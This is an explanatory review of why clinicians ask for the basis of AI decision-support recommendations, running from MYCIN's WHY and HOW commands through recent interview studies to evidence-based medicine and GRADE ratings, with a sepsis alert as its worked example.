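# Why clinicians want to understand the basis of an AI recommendation before acting on it

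## What does it mean to ask for the basis of an AI recommendation?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations to help them decide about a patient's care, and some of it uses artificial intelligence (AI). An AI recommendation is a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a suggested action that such a system gives for a particular patient. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, quote an account of CDS in which the system supplies knowledge and analysis while clinicians, patients and health care organizations make the decision. Clinicians therefore commonly want to know the basis of a recommendation before they act on it. They have wanted this since the first medical advice programs of the 1970s, and the request can mean more than one thing.

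A doctor on a hospital ward might see this message in the electronic record of a 70-year-old woman two days after her hip operation: "High risk of sepsis, consider antibiotics." Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Delaying treatment could kill her if the message is right, but if it is wrong, she gets drugs she doesn't need and her doctor may stop looking for the real problem. The doctor wants to know why antibiotics are a good idea, and three separate things could count as an answer.

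One is evidence for the action, meaning studies and guidelines showing that the recommended treatment benefits patients of this kind. For sepsis, the doctor can consult the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), whose guideline panel had 69 members from 23 countries. The panel recommends antimicrobial drugs immediately, ideally within an hour, for adults with possible, probable or definite septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure), and for adults with probable or definite sepsis without shock. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, the panel suggests a rapid investigation first, with drugs within three hours of the first suspicion if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, it suggests withholding the drugs and watching closely. The panel rates the evidence for all four statements as very low certainty. The doctor cannot determine from a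 "high risk" message alone which statement applies to the woman on the ward.

The doctor may instead want evidence for the system, meaning studies of how accurate the software is and whether using it improves care. Accuracy includes how many of the patients it flags have sepsis and how many cases it misses. It also includes calibration, which means that when the software gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them have the condition. The doctor may also want to know whether anyone has tested the software on patients from places or periods other than those that supplied its data, which researchers call external validation. A trial of antibiotics doesn't provide this evidence. Evidence for the action and evidence for the system together make up the scientific basis of the recommendation.

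The remaining basis is clinical, meaning the facts about this patient, and the reasoning from them, that make the recommendation appropriate for her. Perhaps her temperature is 38.4 °C, her pulse is 115 and her white cell count has gone up. An infected wound could cause these changes, but so could the operation. The doctor needs to know which facts produced the message to judge whether sepsis is probable or only possible, and therefore how quickly to act under the guideline.

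All of this assumes that the doctor knows what the message means. Pierce and colleagues use the term "semantic transparency" for clear and unambiguous use of the terms a system handles. In their example, one common definition of acute kidney injury depends on urine output per kilogram of body weight over 12 hours. A programmer can take "weight" to mean measured, estimated or ideal weight, and output over "12 hours" to mean the output in each hour or the total. These choices change which patients get the label. "Sepsis" in the woman's record could be ambiguous in the same way.

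It is easy to construct versions of the case in which the doctor has one kind of support and lacks the rest:

- The message links to the guideline, but the manufacturer has published no test of the software and the screen shows no patient data. The doctor has evidence for the action only.
- Good studies show that the software finds sepsis reliably, but it displays a bare percentage, and the drug it suggests has no trials behind it in patients like her. The doctor has evidence for the system only.
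- The message lists her temperature, pulse and white cell count and ties them to infection, but nobody has checked how often such messages are right, and the proposed treatment comes with no research. The doctor has a clinical basis only.

The last version is probably the most treacherous, because it looks the most like an answer from a colleague.

### Four kinds of system

How much of this a system can supply depends on how its makers built it. The simplest kind applies written rules. For example, a program using the SIRS criteria, a screening test for sepsis, checks temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white cell count, and raises a flag when at least two of the four are abnormal. The clinical basis is the rule plus the patient's values, and a doctor can check both in seconds. The doctor can also trace the rule to the research behind it through the guideline it came from. The rule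 can still be a poor one or fit the patient badly, even though the doctor can see all of it.

Statistical risk models replace the written rule with a formula. Developers collect the records of many past patients whose outcomes they know, and a fitting procedure chooses a weight for each item in the record. In the common form called logistic regression, the program adds up the weights that apply to a patient to get a score *s*, and converts it into a probability:

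risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a model starts every patient at −4.0, adds 1.0 for a pulse above 110 and adds 1.6 for a high blood lactate level. A patient with both has a score of −1.4, which corresponds to a risk of about 20%. The doctor can see what went into the figure, but the 1.6 reflects an association in old records, and no one chose it for a clinical reason. If doctors mostly order lactate tests for patients who already worry them, part of that weight may reflect the doctors' worry rather than the lactate itself. The basis of such a model is mainly its performance in tests on new patients, though the largest contributions to the score provide a partial clinical basis. Many risk models are far larger, with hundreds of inputs that interact.

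An image classifier takes in the brightness of every point in a picture, such as the woman's chest X-ray, and returns a label such as "pneumonia" and a number. Its developers train it on images that specialists have already labelled. The scientific basis again comes from testing, in this case whether the label agrees with what specialists or later tests found. For the clinical basis, the doctor wants to know what in the image prompted the label, and it helps that she can look at the X-ray herself.

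Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that produce written answers, including clinical advice. A doctor can type in the woman's history and ask whether to start antibiotics. When an LLM works alone, its answer comes from patterns it learned in training, and no sentence in the answer is based on a particular study, even if the sentence names one. Other products add retrieval, in which a search program first finds passages in journals or guidelines and gives them to the LLM with the question. The doctor can read these passages to look for evidence for the action, but she still has to check that they support the answer and that the patients in them resemble hers. Evidence for the system still has to come from testing the LLM's answers.

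### Why a learned model has no list of reasons

Risk models, image classifiers and LLMs all get their weights from training. In the networks behind image classifiers and LLMs, the training program runs an example through the model, compares the output with the correct one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. The result is a long table of numbers that produces good outputs. Nobody wrote a rule such as "a cloudy patch in the lower lung suggests pneumonia", and no single part of the table need correspond to one.

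An engineer with access to the model could print every multiplication behind the label on the woman's X-ray. The printout would be useless to the doctor, because it would run to millions of lines and none would mention lungs. Pierce and colleagues cite a definition of this problem, opacity, as the inability of humans to survey an algorithm, either as a script or as a running process. The usual remedy is a second program that reports which inputs mattered. But as they point out, following other philosophers, the doctor must then ask whether the second program is right.

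An explanation, in the broad sense, is anything a system shows to account for its output, such as weighted factors, a marked image, similar past cases, or a written rationale. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the output, not just what sounds plausible. For example, an LLM asked why it advised antibiotics will produce a fluent paragraph of reasons, but that paragraph is also output, and the doctor cannot assume that it describes how the LLM arrived at its advice.

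### MYCIN and the commands WHY and HOW

Early medical AI had little or none of this difficulty. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and, later, meningitis. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules drawn from infectious disease specialists. Each rule had a number for how strongly the conclusion followed. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, to the rules that could establish it, and prompted the physician for any missing facts those rules required.

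MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to the project's history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe at Stanford added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's question to a physician. A 1973 essay by Gorry, who worked on a kidney disease program at M.I.T., strengthened their interest in explanation. He argued that a program must lay out its steps and facts in terms a physician can understand, so that an expert can correct them. Randall Davis expanded Shortliffe's command into two, WHY and HOW.

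*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a consultation that shows how MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands worked. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying to apply. Earlier answers and rules have established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", 0.8 on MYCIN's scale, that it belongs to a family called Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again shows that the family helps to identify the organism, which is the next goal in the chain. The physician can use HOW to trace an established claim back to its source. For the claim about oxygen, the program shows the rule that produced it, and for the gram stain it prints "You said so", with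 the number of the question she had answered.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a record, the history tree, of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, including why a rule had failed. WHY moved up the tree, HOW moved down it, and a translation routine turned the rules into English. The explanation was almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the text on the screen was a translation of the rule MYCIN had applied. However, *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter by the developers, records that they first wrote the part that chose the drugs as ordinary code. MYCIN could not justify those choices as it justified its diagnoses until William Clancey rewrote that part.

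MYCIN's WHY command gave the clinical basis for a conclusion, showing the facts and the rule that led to it, but not the grounds for the rule. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) discusses a rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN contained none of that information. A physician who already knew about the teeth would find the rule satisfying, while a student could only take it on trust. The developers later added fields to the rules for the author's name and literature references, which made it possible to trace a rule to evidence for the action, but someone had to fill them in by hand.

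Evidence for the quality of MYCIN's advice came from a separate study. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists and three less senior doctors and students. Eight outside specialists then rated these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who had written each one or that one prescriber was a program. MYCIN's prescriptions were acceptable in 65% of ratings, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members. Because the raters judged prescriptions, MYCIN's WHY and HOW explanations did not affect the score. The study used only ten cases, and Yu and colleagues left open whether MYCIN would improve patient care.

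### The 1981 survey

The Stanford team wanted explanations from early on, and their 1974 list of requirements included giving physicians enough information about the program's reasoning to decide whether to follow its recommendation. The project's history adds that physicians are morally and legally responsible for the consequences. The team's view that physicians needed explanations was based on intuition, but Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked physicians about it in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*.

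Teach and Shortliffe received questionnaires from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing and answered before it began. The other 61 responded to a mailing sent to 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated doctors, a response rate of 41%. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers. The questionnaire covered which of eight computing applications the physicians would accept. It also included 17 statements about the expected effects of computer consultation and 15 about what such a system should be able to do, which the researchers scored from −2 to +2.

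| What a system should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

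The ability to explain ranked first among the 15. Half of those who took the course filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their demands had risen overall, but the order of importance had not changed.

These physicians declined to demand perfection, but that does not show that they cared more about explanations than about accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe go further than their data when they write that physicians will reject a system that gives dogmatic advice, however accurate it is, since none of the 15 statements covered that choice. The sample was also almost entirely academic or attached to one medical school, and Teach and Shortliffe concede that they cannot generalise from it with certainty. The study's main weakness here is that the top-ranked statement does not distinguish between the parts of a recommendation's basis. A physician who wanted references and a physician who wanted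 the reasoning about her patient would both have agreed with it, so researchers have had to separate the two in later interviews and surveys.

### From written rules to learned models

Rule-based software, such as the sepsis scores, is still in use. But when developers began to fit models to data instead of writing down what experts told them, they lost the written rules that WHY had displayed. A separate method usually has to produce an explanation of a learned model, and that explanation may not be faithful to the model. Correction also became harder. A specialist who disagreed with one of MYCIN's rules could ask the team to change it, but a learned model often has no single rule to change, so the developers must go back to the data or the training.

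Explanations should help a doctor rely on a system appropriately, which means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily, or to miss what the system did not flag. A doctor might give antibiotics because an alert appeared, or overlook sepsis in another patient because none did. The MYCIN project's history lists persuasion among the reasons for wanting explanations, and Teach and Shortliffe advised that a system should justify its advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms. Persuasion is reasonable when the advice is good, but an explanation that is just as persuasive when the advice is wrong will not help the doctor decide whether to follow it.

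## What do clinicians ask to know before they act, and why?

Since the 1981 survey, researchers have asked clinicians more directly what an explanation should contain, usually by interviewing about a dozen doctors and nurses and showing them a mock-up of a system. These clinicians want to see evidence that the system works and the facts about the patient. Which they mention first depends a good deal on what the interviewer shows them.

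### Evidence for the system and facts about the patient

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units (ICUs) in 2024. Each looked at a prototype that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate. For two patients, the screen showed a correct warning with two different lists of the main factors behind it, each from a different explanation method. For one patient, the vital sign that had triggered the ward's alarm was first on one list and missing from the other.

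The conflict bothered the participants less than one might expect. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, since the staff would have to work out what was wrong with the patient anyway. Nine participants cited evidence and clinical usefulness as reasons for trust. One doctor was in effect asking for external validation, and would trust a system sooner if it had outperformed all the clinicians in a hospital like the doctor's own.

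Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians can tolerate conflicting explanations as long as the prediction is accurate. But a doctor at the bedside does not yet know whether an alert is right. Both warnings in the exercise were correct, so it did not show how these clinicians would have treated two conflicting explanations of a false alarm.

German medical students also put performance first. For *Clinicians’ roles and necessary levels of understanding*, Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 fourth- and fifth-year students about two imagined systems. One guided a surgeon's cuts in the abdomen and the other planned treatment for chronic kidney disease. The students wanted proof that clinicians do better with such a system than without it, and would hardly discuss using it without that proof.

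After that, the students divided. One type, whom Funer and colleagues call "the one relying", is satisfied with good studies and a proper approval process and cares little about how the system gets its answers. One of these students argued that following a system that errs less often than its user is the right decision even when it fails. "The one controlling" wants the same proof but also wants to check each recommendation against the patient. This student asks where the data came from, what its limits are and how the system reached this conclusion. Some students combined the two views. Funer and colleagues trace the split to different ideas of whether a doctor's job is to choose whatever causes the least harm across all patients or to prevent errors in the care of the patient being treated.

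For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) held two group interviews with seven ICU nurses and resident doctors in Bristol, England. One doctor was uncomfortable with a system that recommends an action and preferred to see the patient's data and make the decision. Another would distrust a system that repeatedly flagged a patient as able to leave the unit, but would trust it more if it listed the factors in favour of discharge.

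The students' and the ICU staff's answers are compatible, because the two studies asked different questions. Funer and colleagues asked students about unfamiliar technology that a hospital might adopt, so the students naturally began with evidence for the system. Clark and colleagues gave ICU staff two fictional patients and asked how they make decisions. The doctor with the sepsis message needs both the evidence the students asked for and the information the ICU staff asked for.

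Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands from fields including general practice, surgery, oncology and radiology. Without prompting, about half of them brought up what data the model's developers had used, how large the sample was and how they had validated the result. They also wanted to know how certain the model was about each prediction. According to Röber and colleagues, Tonekaboni and colleagues had already heard much of this in 2019 interviews with ten clinicians who knew AI tools from their work. Those clinicians liked lists of the factors behind a prediction because the lists drew their attention to relevant features of the patient. They found similar past cases less helpful because patients who look alike can fare very differently. They did not think accuracy was sufficient and also wanted a certainty score with each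 prediction.

Radiologists give one another both kinds of basis. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) surveyed roughly 46 radiologists on how they explain their diagnoses to colleagues. Nearly all (96%) point to important features of the image, and 59% use original research articles. Radiologists who ask software for the same things are therefore applying a standard they already use with each other.

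In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), a self-selected panel of 29 people, 24 of whom had used AI professionally, sorted cards describing possible safeguards by importance. Explaining the determining factors, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence were each essential to 68% of participants, while 84% rated the ability to have a human review an automated decision as essential.

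Participants in these interviews mentioned evidence for the action, such as treatment trials, much less often. One likely reason is that most of the systems predict a risk and do not propose a treatment. The kidney system was an exception. One of the German students said that doctors use guidelines to justify what they do, and that anyone who relied on the app without checking its scientific basis would be at fault.

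Developers can also misjudge what form the evidence should take. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance metrics, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output in their normal work and what to do in response to it. Accuracy statistics may be the right evidence about the system but still leave a doctor unsure whether a 20% risk calls for antibiotics.

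### Something to compare with their own judgement

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes what clinicians do with explanations, based on a study at a Norwegian hospital that followed a development team for 18 months and observed clinicians for 73 hours. The team had built a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The developers assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations of how the model worked, but when they showed clinicians mock-ups and asked, they got almost no useful feedback.

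So the team took only the model's prediction into the clinic and waited for questions. The model gave the first infant a risk of 1%, and the clinicians agreed and asked no questions. It also gave the second infant a risk of 1%, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. One of them, whom the researchers call Hanne, asked whether she could see what in the video the prediction was based on.

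The developers then watched three clinicians disagree about another child. One replayed ten seconds of video, pointing and saying very little, until the other two saw what she saw. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window. With the third infant, the overall risk was 8% and the graph rose near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing when it is the only sign.

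The model estimated the eighth infant's risk of cerebral palsy at 76%, but the clinicians thought it was low. Hanne first wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and formally assessed the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the infant more closely.

The graph is more of the model's output, in smaller pieces, and doesn't explain how the model arrives at any of the figures. It was useful because it showed experts where to look. This depended on two conditions that many wards lack. The clinicians could check the same video the model had used, and the team showed them the prediction only after they had decided on further care. They therefore had their own judgement to compare it with, whereas a doctor who reads a sepsis alert before examining the patient does not. Clinicians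 can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only at one to two years of age, so these meetings could not settle who was right about the eighth infant.

German heart specialists also used explanations as a point of comparison. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one other internist. All of them looked at one real patient's predicted risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, based on seven blood values. The researchers explained the prediction in three ways. SHAP calculates how much each value raised or lowered the predicted risk, shown here as coloured bars. Counterfactuals list small changes in the values that would have altered the prediction. Anchors give a set of conditions under which the model makes this prediction.

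| | SHAP | Counterfactuals | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.26 | 2.20 | 2.53 |
| Participants who said it helped them understand the prediction | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Participants who said it agreed with their own reasoning | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Participants positive about what it told them of the model's accuracy | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Participants who saw help in choosing treatment | 4 | 6 | 0 |
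| Participants who saw a use in talking to patients | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first. They could read it quickly once someone had explained what a SHAP value was, and it matched what they already thought more often than the other formats did. One cardiologist had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and the chart confirmed it. Participants still wanted information they would normally check, such as normal ranges and the trend over time. One said that an 83% risk meant little to him unless he knew how far it had risen, but that a tenfold increase would make him call the patient at once.

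The Dutch clinicians whom Röber and colleagues interviewed preferred the same kind of bar chart, though some distrusted it for being so simple. One wondered whether a complex decision could be reduced to a few bars. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh compared explanations of risk predictions in maternal health and chose a combination of methods over any single one in 30 of 42 responses. All 14 had less than five years' experience, so the result is weak evidence of what senior obstetricians want.

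### The reasons clinicians give

Clinicians want to catch errors, and some described how an explanation would help. One German student wanted the surgical system to mark the structures it had recognised before it proposed a cut, so that the surgeon could refuse the cut if the system had mistaken one structure for another. The Bristol staff were equally concerned about their own mistakes. They admitted to missing an abnormal blood test or a previous infection when they were busy, and one nurse welcomed prompts about these. An explanation that lists the relevant facts can therefore help catch the clinician's oversights as well as the software's errors.

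The data can also contain errors. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, studied 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, nurse practitioners, pharmacists and social workers. They used questionnaires, interviews and sessions in which participants thought aloud while using a mock-up. The mock-up showed three hypothetical patients, each with a risk that treatment would fail to control the virus. One participant asked when the clinic had recorded an entry about injection drug use, because staff do not ask about such things at every visit and the entry could be years old.

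Clinicians also want to know whether a recommendation fits the patient. In making their own predictions, the HIV staff looked first at the amount of virus in the blood and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, but they also considered whether the patient had housing, could pay for an appointment or had a supportive family. One said the model would need more than laboratory data to predict better than they did. In Bristol, a nurse pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80 is normal for most people but quite abnormal for some patients. A doctor there said that you have to stand at the end of the bed and look. A list of factors shows clinicians which of these things the system has considered and what they need to add.

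The HIV staff also wanted the explanation to show them what they could act on. One, who could already estimate the risk from the viral load, told the researchers, "I need something to intervene on." Another said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, that was the problem to fix first. But the weights in the explanation are only associations. Even if transport accounted for half of the predicted risk, a bus pass might not halve the real risk. Röber and colleagues warn that people often mistake such explanations for statements about causes.

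Responsibility comes up in nearly every study. Hanne knew that she would be accountable for the final decision, whatever the graph showed. One of the Dutch clinicians separated responsibility from trust, and asked how you could feel comfortable with it "when it's not your own thought". On this view, a doctor could be entirely convinced that a system is accurate and still need its reasons to take responsibility for the decision. Among the HIV staff, worries about authority and liability came mainly from the prescribers. The German students were divided on responsibility, as they had been on understanding. "The one relying" thinks a doctor who uses a proven system and has told the patient about its risks isn't to blame for its errors, while "the one controlling" blames a doctor who follows it blindly. Mingels found that the Dutch clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions,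 yet reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with an error. A later section covers the law on responsibility.

Explaining the recommendation to the patient is a less prominent theme than one might expect. Both types of German student considered it a duty to inform patients, but "the one relying" thought it enough to know the benefits and risks, while "the one controlling" wanted to understand how the system worked. Of the 15 heart specialists, four spoke favourably of using the SHAP chart with patients and two unfavourably. The panel of 29 rejected a proposal to record AI involvement in the prescription or care plan, so wanting to know more about a system does not always mean wanting to document its part in the decision.

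The last reason, keeping one's own skill, has the least evidence. Some of Röber and colleagues' interviewees feared that younger doctors who build their expertise alongside AI would become less critical of it. Some of the German students thought that a clinician should have enough experience to decide without the system, and one wanted to know how to switch its features off and what to fall back on. A Bristol doctor described a more immediate effect, that a doctor offered three options by a system may stop looking for a fourth. These are worries about the future, often about other people, and none of these researchers measured anyone's skill. It is also unclear whether explanations would protect skill. A senior Australian nurse thought that junior staff need explanations most because they are still learning, but a junior doctor could instead read the reasons off the screen and never practise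 finding them.

### When clinicians ask for more, and when for less

Clinicians want more explanation when the stakes are higher or the case is harder. Six of the 14 Australian ICU clinicians said that the need for explanation depends on how complex the patient or the decision is. A nurse said that a system that assigns a bed needs little justification, unlike one that diagnoses pneumonia in a patient who may instead have a chronic lung disease. A senior doctor would trust a system to list the patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose. By that standard, the doctor who receives the message about the 70-year-old woman would need much more explanation to follow "consider antibiotics" than to go and look at her because of "high risk of sepsis."

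Seniority also seems to affect how much explanation clinicians want, but the evidence is weaker than researchers' conclusions suggest. Rahman and colleagues write that less experienced clinicians benefit more from detailed explanations and that experts consult explanations mainly when an output surprises them. Only two of their 14 participants said that experience changes the need for an explanation. Five said that age or experience influences trust, which is different from the need for explanation, since a junior doctor may accept a system more readily and still want it to explain more.

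Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most at first and less as clinicians get to know a tool. This is plausible, and 11 of the 14 said that repeated use and a consistent record would build their trust. However, none of them had experience with an AI-driven tool. Eleven had used other kinds of decision support, and three worked with paper charts. They were predicting how long use would affect their trust, and nobody has yet followed them to check.

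Clinicians have limited time for explanations. A Bristol doctor said that anything requiring several clicks would be a distraction, and the group wanted a short summary with more detail available to those who needed it. Half of the Australian participants asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional. In South Carolina, one member of staff wanted to know exactly how much drug use, missed medication and homelessness each contributed to the risk, while another had no interest in the weights. Two of the Dutch clinicians liked models made of readable rules but thought a long list of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot. A system can meet most of these wishes by putting the detail behind a click, although clinicians then have to decide when to open it.

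Clinicians seem to open an explanation when they disagree with the prediction. One of the HIV staff said they would open it if the system rated a patient as high risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low, but probably wouldn't if the two ratings matched. Wu and colleagues conclude more generally that clinicians need explanations when a prediction diverges from their own reasoning, but the only direct evidence they quote is this one person's account of what they might do. The Norwegian observations are better support, because researchers there watched clinicians show little interest in a prediction they agreed with and start asking questions as soon as one differed from their own view.

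Clinicians save time by reading an explanation only when they disagree with the AI. This can correct a mistake that only one of them has made, but it will rarely catch a mistake they share. Suppose the doctor on the surgical ward already suspects sepsis when the sepsis alert appears. If both are wrong because the operation itself raised the patient's pulse and white cell count, the doctor has no reason to open the explanation that might have made her think again.

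### What clinicians' own accounts cannot show

Sporsem and colleagues' study casts some doubt on the others. Their clinicians could not say what explanation they needed until they had a working system in front of them, and their answer then surprised the developers. Most of the interviews described here took place without such a system. The German students discussed two imagined systems, the Bristol staff talked about fictional patients, and the HIV staff used a mock-up with no model running. Eight of the 15 heart specialists had never used AI at work. These interviews are good evidence of what clinicians value and how they think about their role, but they are much weaker as specifications for a product.

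Ratings of trust need even more caution. Wu and colleagues asked the HIV staff whether the system was trustworthy, and the average rating was 3.88 out of 5. But the risk levels on the screen were illustrations, and the researchers had told participants that they were not predictions for the patients shown. Participants had no predictive performance to judge, so their ratings must reflect something else, perhaps the design, the familiar laboratory values or confidence in the people who built the system.

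Nine of the 15 heart specialists also spoke positively about the SHAP chart as a guide to the model's accuracy. The chart shows which blood values pushed a prediction up or down, but not how often similar predictions are right. Haas and colleagues say their model, built from 173 sets of results and not externally validated, is unfit for clinical use. Five participants said the chart was a poor guide to accuracy. The others may have reasoned that a model is probably good if it relies on the same blood marker as a cardiologist, but such a model can still give badly calibrated risks.

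The most common reason radiologists in the 2026 survey gave for wanting explainable models was to have confidence and trust in using them. This is understandable, but confidence alone is a poor test of an explanation. Telling people about this problem may not help much. The panel in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* hardly changed what it asked for after learning about the possibilities and limits of explanation methods.

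The samples are another weakness. Rahman and colleagues started with their own current and former collaborators, then asked for further names. Haas and colleagues recruited through professional networks, and one of their two interviewers had helped to develop the prototype, which may have made participants less critical of it. No consultants took part in the Bristol interviews. The Norwegian project had hospital and research council funding, but one member of the development team was building a company to sell the system. People who agree to talk about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and figures such as six out of 14 cannot represent a whole profession.

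Asking clinicians which explanations they want also cannot show whether those explanations would improve their decisions. To test that, researchers have to give clinicians some recommendations that the researchers know are wrong, with and without an explanation, and compare how often clinicians reject them.

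## What does evidence-based medicine require of a recommendation?

Evidence-based medicine bases decisions about patients on research findings instead of habit or authority. *Evidence based medicine* (Sackett et al., 1996) defines it as the "conscientious, explicit and judicious use of current best evidence" in decisions about an individual patient. Doctors combine the best available research with clinical expertise, which includes judging whether the research applies to the patient at all. In the 1996 editorial, this expertise must also take the patient's preferences into account. Later definitions, such as the HTA Glossary's entry *evidence-based medicine*, list patients' values as a separate component.

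The requirement to use evidence explicitly is the hardest one for AI to meet. A doctor who gives antibiotics on the basis of an AI recommendation alone has not used evidence explicitly, even if excellent research supports the recommendation, because she cannot name or check that research.

Teachers of evidence-based medicine usually divide it into five steps, which would look like this for the 70-year-old woman with the sepsis message:

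1. Ask a question that research can answer, such as whether antibiotics now make death less likely than a rapid investigation first.
2. Search for the best evidence, starting with guidelines and systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the research on a question.
3. Appraise the evidence by checking whether the research was sound, how large the effect was and whether the patients resembled her.
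4. Apply it, together with what the examination shows and what she wants. She may have reacted badly to an antibiotic before and prefer to wait for a test result.
5. Review how the decision turned out.

The message goes straight to the fourth step. Somebody has already chosen a question and data, and judged the data good enough, but the doctor sees only the suggested action. She has to retrace the first three steps herself or rely on someone who has.

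### How GRADE rates evidence

Guideline panels appraise much of the evidence for doctors. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation.

Certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low, and a panel rates it for each outcome. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Observational studies, which compare patients whom doctors chose to treat differently, usually start at low. The panel then lowers the rating if it finds any of five problems:

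- flaws in how researchers ran the studies (risk of bias)
- results that differ from study to study without a good reason (inconsistency)
- patients, treatments or outcomes unlike the ones in question (indirectness)
- too few patients or events to pin down the size of the effect (imprecision)
- signs that unfavourable results never appeared in print (publication bias)

A panel can also raise the rating, mostly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, grows with the dose, or appears despite likely distortions that would tend to hide it.

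Antibiotics for sepsis show how a standard treatment can receive a very low evidence rating. Researchers can hardly ask doctors to delay treatment at random in patients who may be dying, so they compare patients who got the drugs early with those who got them late. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But patients treated late may have differed in other ways, such as having vaguer symptoms or more illnesses that made sepsis harder to recognize.

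A recommendation is strong if nearly all well-informed patients would want the treatment, and conditional if the right choice depends more on the patient. The panel decides which it is by weighing benefit against harm and considering the certainty of the evidence, what patients value and often the cost. By convention, panels write "we recommend" for a strong recommendation and "we suggest" for a conditional one. By that convention, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign gives strong advice on septic shock based on evidence of very low certainty. GRADE discourages this combination but allows it when a condition can kill quickly and the treatment does comparatively little harm. An AI system that displayed "strong recommendation" without the certainty of the evidence could mislead a doctor who takes "strong" to mean "proven".

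An AI system that suggests antibiotics doesn't change the rating of the studies behind them, so a panel can grade the evidence for the action as usual. The panel may have to think harder about indirectness, though, because the patients in those studies were people whom doctors had recognised as septic. If software flags patients hours earlier, when they have fewer signs, some may benefit less from the drugs, and some may never have developed sepsis.

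### From stored records to patient outcomes

Evidence for the system needs its own assessment, and reviewers can use GRADE for this too. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments* (Hwang, Bond and Powell, 2020) reviewed automated alerts using GRADE and QUADAS-2, a tool for judging bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy.

The weakest evidence comes from testing a model on stored records from the same hospitals that supplied its training data. Both sets of patients had the same doctors, laboratories and record-keeping, so the result tends to overstate how well the model would perform elsewhere. External validation avoids this problem by testing the model on patients from other hospitals. A prospective study is more demanding still, because the system has to score patients as they come in, using whatever the record holds at that moment. Hospitals can run such a study silently, storing the scores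 without showing them to clinicians.

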